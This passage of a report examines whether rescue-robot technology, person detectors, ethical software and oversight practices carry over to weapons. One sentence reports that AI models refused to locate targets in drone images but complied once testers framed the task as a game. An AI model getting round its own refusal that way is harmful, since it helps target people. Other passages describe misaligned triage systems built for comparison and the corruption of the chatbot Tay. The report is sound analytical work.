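| Predictability | Does it behave as expected in its intended use? | Recheck |
| Public information | Do people know what it does and how to act near it? | Worse |
| Respectful behaviour | If it plays on emotions, does it avoid giving offence? | Same |
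| Responsibility | Can investigators tell who was responsible? | Recheck |
| Robot-user interface | Can a casualty or other non-operator understand it? | Drops out |
| Partner errors | Does it cope with mistakes by those people? | Drops out |
| Override | Can the operator always regain control? | Same |
| Control of autonomy | Can the operator control it well enough under pressure? | Recheck |
| Distribution of control | Does it keep each user to authorised tasks? | Recheck |
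| Ethical decision framing | Does the display steer the operator's choices? | Worse |
| Operator training | Is the training adequate? | Recheck |
| Operator errors | Does it cope with the operator's mistakes? | Recheck |
| Training data | Can operators see the data behind learned behaviour? | Same |
| Effects on population | Might it change local people's political feelings? | Worse |
| Emergent properties | Might it act unexpectedly alongside other robots? | Same |
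| Environmental effects | Does it harm nature or wildlife? | Recheck |
| Untrained people | Whom might it meet, and is that safe? | Worse |
| Cybersecurity | Can it resist hacking and false signals? | Recheck |
| Dual use management | Did designers reduce the risk of harmful conversion? | Worse |
| Misuse prevention | Does the design hinder use outside its purpose? | Worse |
| Personal data | Does it protect the data it collects? | Same |
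| Severe accidents | Could a rare accident affect wider society? | Same |

Only eight of the 29 ratings still hold once the robot carries a weapon. Two criteria are rated grey because the armed robot has no casualty to deal with, and grey ratings don't count in the overall assessment. Evaluators therefore stop asking whether a frightened person can understand the robot just when misunderstanding it becomes dangerous. They should probably keep asking this about bystanders.

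Set B makes up for some of this. The ratings below are for the armed robot, with the operator still choosing every target.

| Set B criterion | What evaluators ask | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of lethality | Do the design and the intended use match, and are unintended deaths very unlikely? | Red |
| Limits in time and space | Can users confine it to a set area and period, and will they? | Amber |
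| Lawfulness | Does a person control any weighing of civilian harm against military gain? | Green |
| Targeting | Does it reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones? | Grey |
| Bias prevention | Did developers deal with bias in identifying targets? | Red |
| Wider harmful uses | Does the design confine it to its original harmful purpose? | Red |
| Type of war theatre | Will it work where civilians are rare and easy to tell apart from fighters? | Red |
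| Public opinion | Has there been a serious public debate? | Grey |

The robot gets red for lethality because its designers meant it to be harmless but its users mean it to kill. A purpose-built weapon could get amber if tests showed that unintended deaths were extremely unlikely. The weapon could rate better because its designers, who meant it to kill, would at least have tested for that. Any robot meant for combat on land gets red for war theatre, however good it is.

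If software chose the targets, the rating for targeting would be amber or red instead of grey until tests showed that the choices were reliable. Lawfulness would also lose its green rating unless a person still controlled how civilian harm was weighed.

Christen and colleagues also require a full new evaluation when a robot moves between military and civilian use, in either direction. If an army gave its evacuation robots to a fire service, they would need re-evaluation even if they had not been modified. This precaution is sensible because the old ratings depend on who uses the robot and whom it meets.

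### Would the schema have caught Dallas?

In July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas and then held out in a college building. After negotiations failed, police sent in a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives and detonated them, killing him. His death was not a mishap as MIL-STD-882E defines the term, because the police intended it. The case is a good test of the schema, even though the schema came out over a year later.

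It is unclear whether the schema even applies to this robot. Christen and colleagues exclude tools under complete human control, and the police drove the robot by remote control. But a robot that can drive over varied ground scores "high" for mobility, which automatically brings it under the schema. They recommend using the schema in cases of doubt, so this section assumes that the evaluators do.

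The answer about intent depends on when evaluators ask. The robot had no weapon when the police bought it. Christen and colleagues tell evaluators to ignore misuse unless it is reasonably foreseeable, and they give a rescue robot carrying a bomb as an example of misuse that is not. Before 2016, a buyer could fairly have said that nobody expected police to use a robot this way. That argument has been much weaker since the Dallas case, which anyone buying a bomb-disposal robot for a police force can look up.

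A strict evaluator might have answered yes even then. Moving explosives is part of a bomb-disposal robot's job, so adding some is arguably "effortless". The schema also covers weapons that users add after buying a robot, which describes Dallas well. Two careful evaluators could read the same page and disagree about whether set B applies, which is a real weakness.

If they answered no, the problem would still come up in set A, under dual use and misuse prevention. Set A wouldn't offer much of a solution, though, because a robot that can carry a bomb out of a building can also carry one in. Some manufacturers have forbidden customers to arm their robots, a rule that doesn't depend on the robot's design.

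If they answered yes, the robot would get a clear red for lethality because its users killed with a non-lethal machine. Lawfulness would be green because people made every decision, and the war-theatre criterion would be grey because this was police work. Public opinion would also be grey if nobody had debated such a use beforehand. Red would make more sense there, because with a grey rating, a police force would lose nothing by avoiding the debate.

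The rule on fresh evaluations would not have helped either, because the robot stayed with the police throughout and only its payload and purpose changed. A better rule would also require a new evaluation whenever someone adds a weapon or decides to use the robot to harm people, much as NIST's guide calls for new tests after a change of configuration. A police force is not going to work through 37 criteria during a siege, so it would have to decide beforehand whether its robots may ever be used to kill.

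## Can software that finds survivors be trusted to choose targets?

In Dallas, people decided who the target was. An autonomous weapon leaves that decision to software. The closest thing a rescue robot has is a person detector, a program that picks out people in camera images. The code is easy to transfer to a weapon, but rescue developers tune it to avoid missing survivors, even if that means more false detections, which in a weapon could lead to an attack on the wrong target. They also train it only to find people, not to judge whether someone is a legitimate target.

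### Training and scoring a person detector

Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues (2025) used a fairly typical method in *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment*. In July 2024 they flew drones over 28 participants on Učka, a mountain in Croatia. Three people drew a box around everyone they could find in the photos, and two others checked the boxes. A script cut each photo into small overlapping squares, which the team used to further train YOLOv8, a popular detector already trained on everyday photographs. For a new photo, the detector draws its own boxes and gives each a score between 0 and 1. The user sets a threshold and ignores any box that scores below it.

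Recall is the share of the people present that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its detections that are people. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-people that it flags as people. Nobody can count the non-people in a photo of a hillside, so rescue studies often report false alarms per image instead.

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors on two older rescue datasets. In staged rescue scenes with 1,097 people, one detector found about 964 of them and raised 33 false alarms (88% recall, 97% precision). With simulated sun glare added to the same photos, it found about 690 people and raised 655 false alarms (63% recall, 51% precision).

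With a lower threshold, a detector generally finds more people but also raises more false alarms. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) ran a standard detector on photos from mountain search exercises. Lowering the threshold increased the share of people it found from 45% to 53%, and false alarms from 0.87 to 1.68 per image.

### Good scores that don't travel

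Tests on Mount Učka show that high recall in one test may not carry over to another. In photos where each pixel covered 2 to 2.5 cm of ground, recall on the July data was 95%. In October, 78 volunteers spread out over the mountain on a treasure hunt while drones searched for them. At the same resolution, recall was 68% in one search mission and 37% in another. A third mission recorded too few people to give a useful figure. Dumenčić and colleagues attribute the drop to different cameras and more varied scenes, since the July participants had mostly walked in groups along one path.

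Darkness is worse. Vinaykumar and Kamasani's three detectors found between 75% and 89% of the people in clear daylight photos, but found nobody after the researchers darkened the photos to a dim dusk. The two work at a high school and simulated most of their conditions, but they published their code and results. They also tested one detector on 300 real night photos from a drone, and it found 2 of 759 people. Those photos showed city scenes, unlike its training data, so darkness may not explain the whole failure.

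A change of viewpoint can be nearly as bad. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ForestPersons*, photographed people under trees from about head height. They scored detectors on average precision, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds. A detector trained on mountain photos taken from above scored 71 out of 100 on similar photos and 0.3 on the forest photos. Both datasets are for rescue, so the detector failed to transfer even between rescue tasks.

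Detection software has also performed poorly in a real search. After the hiker Patricia Wu-Murad disappeared in Japan in 2023, Manzini and Murphy (*Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, 2023) ran a detector on 18,759 images from the search. The detector had matched the best published results on a benchmark, but in these images it often marked rocks and branches as people and missed members of the search team. Reviewers checked more than a thousand flagged images and passed four to the searchers, but none of this led to the hiker.

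### The expensive mistake changes sides

The false alarms were frustrating, but they only wasted time. In a weapon, false alarms would kill people, so the detection threshold has to be higher.

Let *p* be the probability that a detection is correct, C_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). Ignoring the detection costs *p* × C_FN on average, and acting on it costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Acting is therefore cheaper when

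*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This is a standard result, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) derives it the same way. If missing a survivor is 1,000 times as bad as walking over to look at a rock, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001, so rescuers should check anything with even a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a person. If shooting the wrong person is 1,000 times as bad as letting a fighter go, the threshold is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999.

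The ratio of 1,000 is illustrative. A rescue team with one helicopter can't visit a thousand rocks for each survivor, and a soldier under fire may think that missing an attacker is almost as bad as shooting the wrong person. If both errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5. Choosing the right ratio is a moral and legal judgement, so it can't be found in a dataset. The law of war favours a higher ratio, because soldiers who doubt whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one.

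In theory, an army could adapt a rescue detector by changing one number, but that assumes the detector's score is a probability, and it usually isn't. Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that the threshold that best balanced precision and recall was 0.30 for one detector and 0.96 for another on the same dataset. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed cost thresholds can't guarantee error rates when a classifier is overconfident.

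Engineers can recalibrate the scores, but someone has to check the result. To show that detections above the threshold are right 99.9% of the time, the checker needs about 3,000 such detections without a mistake, the same number as for the ramp lane. Even then, the result may not hold at other locations. Venkat and Anjali set thresholds at one location to allow a chosen number of false alarms, and at new locations the standard detector exceeded that number by 1.7 to 3.4 times.

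### Fifty targets among a thousand people

Even a classifier with a known, stable error rate can be wrong about most of the people it flags. If 50 of the 1,000 people in a town were lawful targets, a classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would correctly flag 45 of them. It would also flag 47 or 48 of the other 950 people, so slightly more than half of the people it flagged would not be lawful targets.

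The result depends heavily on how common targets are, as the same classifier shows in three places:

| Lawful targets per 1,000 people | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 50 | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |

An army that tested this classifier on a front line, where many of the people are fighters, would overestimate how well it would work in a town. In the town, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 21,000, with no loss of recall, for no more than one flag in a thousand to be wrong.

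The scores are misleading in the same way. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives a rule for adjusting a threshold when the mix of cases changes. If developers trained the software on equal numbers of targets and non-targets, a person in our town who scored 0.95 would have only a 50% chance of being a target.

A rescue team would probably be very happy with the same figures. If 50 of 1,000 warm spots in a thermal image were survivors, the team would find 45 of them and make about 48 wasted trips.

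### "Person" is not a legal category

The town example depends on the assumption that software can recognise a lawful target, if imperfectly. Software can't learn to do this from rescue data. ForestPersons contains 204,078 labelled figures. The labels record where each person is, whether they are standing, sitting or lying down, and how much of them is visible, but not who they are or what they are doing, because a rescuer will help them regardless.

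The law of war protects civilians, as well as fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, so those missing facts determine whether a person may be attacked. Someone lying in the grass might be wounded, asleep, hiding or aiming a rifle. A white flag is visible, but much else depends on what happened a minute ago or what the person intends. A sharper camera can't supply that information, and a run-time monitor fails for lack of the same information.

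More labels would help only partly. An army could train a detector on images of soldiers in uniform, but those labels would mark uniforms, which wounded soldiers also wear and many fighters don't.

Most existing autonomous weapons avoid the problem because they attack objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) report *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) lists incoming missiles, tanks and radars among the things they recognise. A radar's radio signal is good evidence of what it is, but a human shape is not good evidence of whether a person may be attacked. In 2019 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapon in use that attacked people without human authorisation. Two years later a UN panel reported a case in Libya that *The Ethical Assessment of Autonomous Systems in Practice* (2021) calls the first to be officially recognised.

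Even what counts as a false alarm depends on the task. Manzini and Murphy complain that some rescue datasets treat detecting a dropped backpack as a mistake, although searchers would want to find it. For *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) later collected 31,897 forest images, mainly to teach detectors to find lost clothes, bags and shoes. An abandoned jacket may be an important clue for a rescue robot, but a weapon that fires at one has made an error, and the person who dropped it may be nearby.

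### People who want to fool it

Unlike a lost hiker, who normally wants to be seen, a fighter has good reason to hide, and hiding doesn't take much effort. When Venkat and Anjali filmed a volunteer lying or sitting still in earth-coloured clothes, their detectors' top 16 candidates included the person in at most 7.5% of frames.

Deception also makes the error rates unreliable. A 5% false-alarm rate is an average over people who weren't trying to affect the result. Once an enemy finds a trick that reliably fools the detector, it can keep using it, and the average no longer describes how often the detector is wrong. The ICRC warns that machine learning is already hard to predict and rely on, and that its vulnerability to "tricking or spoofing" makes this worse.

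Fighters can hide their status as well as their bodies. Some pretend to surrender in order to attack, which is illegal. Attackers can exploit software that always treats raised hands as surrender, but software that ignores raised hands will shoot people who are really giving up. Changing the threshold for recognizing surrender reduces one of these errors only by increasing the other.

### What passed between relief work and the military

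Image analysis has nevertheless moved between humanitarian and military users. The best-documented case is a series of contests run by the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. For the first contest, in 2018, DIU and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US military and intelligence agencies, released satellite images with more than a million labelled objects. DSIAC's *Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA)* (2019) describes the aim as solutions for both "national security and disaster response".

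The second contest, xView2, was for software that compares satellite images from before and after a disaster and rates the damage to each building. Its dataset has over 800,000 labelled buildings, according to *xBD* (2019). Fire and hurricane agencies used different damage scales, so the organisers first had to agree on one. They settled on four levels, from no damage to destroyed, according to AFCEA's *Detecting Change With Artificial Intelligence*. Responders then used the winning software after Californian wildfires and several hurricanes. DIU's *xView Challenge Series* lists the World Bank, the UN's satellite centre and the same intelligence agency among the users.

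So a military office paid for a tool that helped disaster victims. There are also signs of interest in using disaster research for military purposes, though they don't show that anyone has done so. In 2022 someone asked a Pentagon information service about automating battle damage assessment, which tells an army what a strike destroyed. The reply, *Machine Learning (ML) to Detect Battle Damage Using Satellite Images* (Knight, 2022), included xView2 among the disaster research that might carry over.

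There is better evidence that the method partly works in a war. Risso, Goffi and colleagues (2025), in *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones*, tested networks from the winning xView2 entry on 6,310 buildings in Mariupol, Ukraine. The aim was humanitarian, and one of the researchers works for the Italian Red Cross. Their best models, some of them retrained on local images, reached an F1 score of 69% with two damage levels and 59% with three. (F1 is an average of precision and recall that drops sharply if either is low.)

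xView2 carries over better than a person detector because a collapsed roof looks much the same to a relief worker and an artillery officer. A building's damage is a physical fact, and the picture shows most of it. Whether the building was a lawful target is a separate question, and xView2 was never meant to answer it.

### Could better detection spare civilians?

Soldiers also misidentify people, so a weapon doesn't need perfect software to improve on them. The ICRC accepts that military uses of AI and robotics may bring benefits if they help armies reduce harm to civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin goes further and argues that engineers can program ethical limits into a weapon. Rescue benchmarks can't show whether software would do better than soldiers, because they don't measure how often either mistakes a civilian for a fighter. The ICRC doubts that autonomous weapons could comply with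 the law outside very narrow scenarios and simple environments.

The argument for reusing a survivor detector is much stronger if the detector can only stop an attack. Suppose a person has chosen a vehicle as the target, and software checks the street for anyone nearby and holds fire if it finds them. The label "person" is enough here, because the software doesn't need to know who the bystander is. As in rescue, missing a person is worse than a false alarm, so the rescue threshold of about 0.001 makes sense. Most of what rescue researchers have learned about raising recall would apply directly.

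This use also inherits the worst failure of rescue detectors, which is that they give no warning when they fail. A drone that missed 757 of 759 people at night would report a clear street. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that an operator can't tell an empty scene from one where the detector isn't working. They suggest having the drone measure the light, which takes few resources, and restricting the detector where it doesn't work. A weapon could use the same measurement to hold fire whenever it is too dark to check for people.

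## Can ethical rules built into a helping robot be reversed?

A weapon that holds fire whenever its camera detects a person follows a simple ethical rule. Anyone who controls the software could reverse the rule so that the weapon fired only when it detected a person, and the detector would work just as well. Helping robots can have the same weakness. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) changed a single line of code in a robot that helped its partner win a game. One change made the robot compete with its partner, and another made it trick its partner into losing.

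### A shell game with two robots

In a shell game, a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and the player bets on which one. Vanderelst and Winfield imagined a player whose robot assistant can see through the cups. Their laboratory version used two Naos, humanoid robots 60 cm tall, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. Two spots on the floor served as buttons, which a robot pressed by walking onto them. One Nao played the human and the other played the assistant, and the experimenters gave only the assistant the correct answer.

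The assistant ran an ethical layer, which is software that predicts the results of a robot's possible actions and permits, blocks or forces them according to coded rules. About once a second, the layer went through three steps:

1. It generated five candidate actions: do nothing, walk to the left button, walk to the right button, point to the left button, or point to the right button.
2. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action. It inferred the human's goal from the direction of walking, and assumed that the human would obey if the assistant pointed. It also assumed that the robots would stop if they came within half a metre of each other.
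3. It evaluated each outcome with a score and forced the action with the highest score, as long as the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2.

The score was

*q* = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

where *d* is the distance in metres from a robot's predicted final position to the wrong button. A robot that ends up on the wrong button has *d* = 0 and a score of 1/(1 + e^2.5), or about 0.08. At *d* = 2 the score is almost exactly 1.

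The layer calculated one *q* for the human and another for the robot. Vanderelst and Winfield changed the line of code that determined which value the robot used. The helpful robot used the human's *q*, the competitive robot used its own, and the aggressive robot used the negative of the human's.

Suppose the buttons are 2 metres apart. The table gives the scores for three of the five actions, leaving out the two in which the assistant walks.

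| Human is heading for | Assistant's action | Human's final *d* | Helpful score | Aggressive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong button | Does nothing | 0 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Wrong button | Points to correct button | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong button | Points to wrong button | 0 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Correct button | Does nothing | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Correct button | Points to correct button | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Correct button | Points to wrong button | 0 | 0.08 | −0.08 |

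The helpful robot corrects a human who is about to lose and otherwise leaves them alone. The aggressive robot does not help a human who is about to lose, and misdirects one who is about to win. The competitive robot ignores the human and walks to the correct button itself. Vanderelst and Winfield plotted three runs of each case, and the robots behaved as expected from the scores.

In the competitive version, the formula barely favours walking to the correct button over standing still. If the assistant starts 1.5 metres from the wrong button, standing still already scores 0.999996, and walking to the correct button adds less than 0.000004, because the formula rewards distance from the wrong button rather than arrival at the correct one. The formula was enough for this game, but it contained little that could be called ethics.

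### How much does one changed line prove?

The experiment supports the narrow claim that software able to calculate how to protect someone can also calculate how to harm them. The code that generated actions and predicted their results was identical in all three robots, so two of the ethical layer's three parts carried over to a hostile robot unchanged, and the third needed only a minus sign. Vanderelst and Winfield expect the problem to grow, because a robot needs to model people's weaknesses and preferences to help them well, and an unscrupulous manufacturer could exploit the same model.

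The game can't show how well any of this would work on people, because the "human" was a robot programmed to go wherever the assistant pointed. The experimenters therefore assumed that the deception would succeed, but a real player would probably stop listening after the first bad tip.

Reversing the score also gave the robot no new abilities. The helpful assistant could already point to the wrong button. A stretcher robot with a reversed score might drive at people or abandon a casualty, but it couldn't shoot anyone, and it would be no better at identifying lawful targets.

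Reversing many rules wouldn't turn a robot into an effective weapon either. A reversed speed limit, for example, would forbid the robot to drive slowly, which would be dangerous but of little use as a weapon. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) argue more generally in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that ethical and unethical behaviour are not necessarily symmetrical.

Some people don't find the result very worrying. In Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, the philosopher Erica Neely points out that someone could drop a heavy object out of a window onto a person's head, yet nobody insists that all objects be light. Neely is right that we can't demand machines that nobody can misuse. But a reversed ethical layer is more useful to an attacker than an ordinary robot because it predicts where the victim will walk next, which a heavy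 object doesn't do.

### Protecting the rules

Vanderelst and Winfield suggest a technical defence in which a robot connects to a secure server that checks its ethical rules, and a failed check disables the robot. They consider this feasible but doubt it would stop determined hackers or designers, and they look to legislation instead.

Rubble can also cut off a robot's radio, as it did the Solem's, and a rescue robot that shuts down whenever it can't reach a server would be useless there. Engineers could have the robot check in before each mission and then work offline, but that check wouldn't stop anyone who captured it in the field.

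Winfield restated the problem in 2019, in the same collection as Neely. The robot's ethical rules are expressed in a few lines of code, which makes those lines "a single point of vulnerability". Hackers can attack any robot, but Winfield considers ethical robots unusually vulnerable because corrupting their rules has such dangerous consequences. If ethical robots ever become practical, Winfield wants them to face stricter verification and validation than other robots, and closer oversight once they are in use.

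Unfortunately, the same few lines also make the rules easy to inspect. Charisi and colleagues, who include Winfield, want robots to carry their ethics in a standard format that regulators can read, along with a recorder that lets accident investigators reconstruct each decision. They acknowledge that the readable file would need protection from hackers.

Spreading the rules through a neural network would remove the single point of attack, but it would make the rules much harder for regulators to check and wouldn't necessarily make them harder to subvert. In 2016, users of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversation, taught it to make offensive statements without touching its code, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that general-purpose AI models usually complied when asked to find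 people and targets in drone and satellite images, and that those that refused complied once the testers made the task seem like a game.

### From weapons to patient care

Ethical software has also moved from weapons to care. Ronald Arkin, who supervised rescue roboticist Robin Murphy's doctorate, designed the "ethical governor" for armed military robots. The governor limits a robot's choices with rules derived from an ethical theory, which Charisi and colleagues describe as the most common approach in the literature on rule-based machine ethics.

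The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. It turns sensor readings and mission information into statements about the situation, such as what the target is and what is near it. It then compares these statements with coded rules from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, a force's own orders about when to shoot. The governor allows an attack only if no rule forbids it and at least one requires it.

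If an attack passes this check, the governor then tests whether it is proportionate. It estimates the damage from the available weapons and ways of firing them, and searches for the option that achieves the military aim with the least harm to civilians. If every option would do too much harm for the military gain, the governor blocks the attack.

Arkin and colleagues later adapted the governor for a robot that helps people with Parkinson's disease and their carers get along. The disease can stiffen a patient's face, so a carer may wrongly think the patient is cold or uninterested. The adapted governor has rules about how patient and carer should treat each other. When the robot detects a breach, such as an angry outburst, it steps in with words or gestures.

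Arkin's team could reuse the general design but had to replace the law of war with rules suited to care. The robot now had to start an action rather than block one. Mistakes also became much less serious. A care robot that misreads a raised voice causes an awkward interruption, so its designers can let it act on fairly weak evidence.

Critics of the military version object that the governor's decisions depend on the accuracy of the statements it starts from, so it will not catch any mistake in them about who is a fighter.

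Proportionality is an even harder problem, because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) shows how easily a designer can assume this difficulty away. It describes a hypothetical autonomous weapon with two scores, one for protecting its own side's forces and one for proportionality. A higher protection score makes an attack more likely, and a higher proportionality score makes permission more likely. The example assumes that trusted subsystems supply reliable values for both, but building those subsystems would mean solving most of the problem.

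Other critics reject the project itself. Elke Schwarz argues in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs) that responsibility in war remains human. She wants people to ask whether what they are doing now will lead to a more violent future, instead of how to make weapons comply with the law.

Arkin's main defence is that the governor only has to do better than human soldiers, who sometimes kill out of fear or anger. A robot can also hold fire until it is shot at, since losing a machine is better than killing a civilian. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the governor staying in place. An attacker who removes the governor from an armed robot has a working weapon with no restraint, whereas making the shell-game robot hostile requires altering its evaluation.

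### What a proof can and can't establish

Engineers can use formal proof to check that a robot follows its ethical rules. In model checking, the most popular method, a program checks every possible run of the system against a precisely stated requirement.

The method transfers easily between rescue and other uses. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists one set of tools that researchers applied to a RoboCup rescue scenario, a satellite and a pilotless aircraft. Nothing about such tools would prevent their use on a weapon.

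The hard part is choosing what to prove. Engineers verifying the shell-game assistant could prove that it always takes the action with the highest score, but all three versions do that, including the aggressive one. Proving instead that it never points to the wrong button would rule out the aggressive version but not the competitive one, which never points at anything. To single out the helpful version, the engineers would also have to prove that the assistant points to the correct button whenever the human heads for the wrong one.

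Someone who knows what the robot is for has to supply that requirement. Even then, the proof would show only that the assistant gives good advice. Whether the human wins depends on them following that advice, which is an assumption built into the model.

The same limits apply to more sophisticated designs. Charisi and colleagues describe software that ranks principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", then picks the action that violates the least important ones. Other parts of the system have to supply the information about which principles each action would violate. A proof would take this information and the ranking as given, so an army could rank completing the mission above sparing civilians and still get a valid proof.

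Validating a robot's ethics is harder than validating its start-up time, because designers, users and regulators may disagree about which ethical rules the robot should follow, and a proof can't settle that disagreement. A proof also covers only the code that the engineers analysed, so it no longer applies if someone later changes even one line.

### In the Moment: choosing whose values to copy

*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes a programme to build software for battlefield triage, which means deciding whom to treat first. DARPA wants the software to match the priorities of trusted people rather than follow a single set of rules chosen as correct. It also wants to know whether medics are more willing to hand decisions to software that decides as they would.

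McVay, de Visser and colleagues describe the evaluation in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. Medics first answer questions that measure how much they favour patients who were not to blame for the situation, how much they favour their own unit, how much they protect themselves, and whether they search for more casualties or stay with the ones they have. The researchers then show each medic decisions by AI systems that closely match the medic's answers, differ from them, or have not been aligned. The medic rates how much they trust each system.

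The team recruited 75 military participants, mostly combat medics, and reports results for 64. Closer alignment went with more trust, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust ratings. When participants had to delegate to either an aligned or an unaligned system, they picked the aligned one 85% of the time. Both options were AI systems, so this doesn't show that medics would hand over 85% of their decisions.

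A system can match a medic's values even when those values are wrong. The law of war lets medics set the order of treatment only on urgent medical grounds. If a medic favours their own unit, a system aligned with that medic will copy the preference, and the medic may trust the system more as a result.

Reversing the values is a standard feature here, because the evaluators need misaligned systems for comparison. Other triage research makes the switch even simpler. With *ALIGN* (2025), a user selects values by loading a different system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives. *DecisionFlow* (2025) has a high and a low setting for each of six attributes, including fairness. Vanderelst and Winfield had to edit code, but a user of these systems only has to choose different instructions.

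In October 2025 British military medics tried the programme's methods at Colchester and Brize Norton. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, participants reviewed decisions by aligned and misaligned "medics" and learned only afterwards that these were AI. The account describes the trial's design but reports no results.

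The programme has since moved away from medicine. DARPA (2022) planned two years on triage in small units, followed by 18 months on mass-casualty events. But by January 2026 the second phase was about cybersecurity, according to *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) by Kitware, a software company that works on the programme. Kitware says DARPA wants people to delegate 85% of decisions to AI, up from 60% in the first phase. The company presents the move as evidence that the approach transfers between fields. It does show this, but each field needs its own attributes, and people have to measure trust again.

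### ASIMOV: scoring the ethics of weapons

ASIMOV, another DARPA programme, tries to measure how well autonomous weapons follow human ethical norms. It develops tests, not weapons or the software that controls them. DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

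The clearest result so far is probably *REBAR*, a benchmark that Diller, Barnes and colleagues published in May 2026. They credit DARPA funding without naming ASIMOV, but the team includes people from Kitware, which says it has a $3.9 million ASIMOV contract (Kitware, 2024), and from Duality, one of Kitware's partners on the programme. They also build on earlier research on aligning AI for medical triage, so work on the ethics of choosing patients has already contributed something to the testing of weapons.

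REBAR starts from five broad principles that an advisory board proposed for the Pentagon in 2019, such as reliability and the ability to shut a system down. It breaks these into 135 things that a simulator can measure. Each measurement gets a difficulty rating based on the easiest condition in that run. For example, a search for vehicles in light rain and thick fog gets a low rating, because a success shows only that the drone can cope with light rain.

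A robot that passes a test scores that test's difficulty rating. Its overall score for a run is the lowest score among the tests it passed, and a separate confidence figure gives the share of tests it passed. A buyer who saw only the score could therefore prefer the worse performance. In one of Diller and colleagues' examples, a robot passes three tests rated 30, 50 and 80, for a score of 30 and 100% confidence. If it fails the easiest test, its score rises to 50 and its confidence drops to about 67%.

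Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark on a simulated drone that searched for military targets such as a mobile radar. Across 215 set-ups, the drone was good at recognising objects, telling civilians from enemies and completing its mission. But it often marked targets close to civilians, even in easy conditions, and the researchers concluded that nobody should deploy it where there are likely to be civilians.

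This result is useful because a test of mission success alone would have made the drone look ready. It is not very surprising, though, since the researchers' conditions for engaging a target concern how confidently and consistently the drone has identified it, and none mentions bystanders. The benchmark exposed a missing rule, which is easier than judging whether a rule is good.

A high score would not show that the rules were good either. DARPA's *ASIMOV* defines the values to be measured as those that guide military personnel during operations, and treats following the commander's intent as a key part of them. Users of REBAR can also adjust the difficulty ratings. That makes sense for a benchmark that has to cover many missions, but it lets an army raise its score without improving the robot. Because REBAR runs in simulation, it can't test whether a physical kill switch works or how well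 the robot resists tampering.

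## Does human oversight work the same way in rescue and in combat?

A kill switch helps only if someone is watching the robot, understands what it is doing and has time to press the switch. Rescue teams have learned how crew size and fatigue affect this kind of supervision, and those lessons apply to soldiers too. But rescue supervisors usually have more time, can more often let the robot wait, and may hear from the people it is dealing with, and an army can't count on any of these advantages.

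### How rescue teams supervise robots

In the field, several people often look after one robot. In *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, Murphy describes CRASAR's drone flights at the Kilauea eruption in Hawaii in May 2018. Two of the three squads had a pilot, a visual observer and a data manager, and the third had only a pilot and an observer. In experiments that Murphy cites, two responders sharing a robot were nine times better at finding a victim than one responder alone.

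Human error still accounts for more than half of robot failures at disasters. At Kilauea, one crew worked a full day and then got called out for the night. A mapping mission took three attempts, presumably because the pilot or data manager had set something up wrong. Another pilot's drone hovered instead of taking pictures because nobody had reset an altitude limit from a flight on the mainland. Murphy blames lack of sleep. Both missions relied on autonomous flight software, which added settings that tired people could get wrong.

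David Woods, who studies how people work with complex machines, named a "law of autonomy" after Murphy's findings. It holds that deployed robots will be less autonomous than intended, and that this will create or worsen a shortage of ways for them to coordinate with the people who need their help. The coordination problem matters more, because a team that expected the robot to work alone may have nobody ready to step in. In *Envisioning human-robot coordination in future operations*, Woods, Tittle and colleagues (2004) blame developers for underestimating how much coordination their machines need. The law is a pattern drawn from case studies, so it can't be used to predict how far a particular robot will fall short.

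In an interview with Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025), Murphy recalled assuming that rescue robots "would all be autonomous" and then finding that operations "have to be co-operative".

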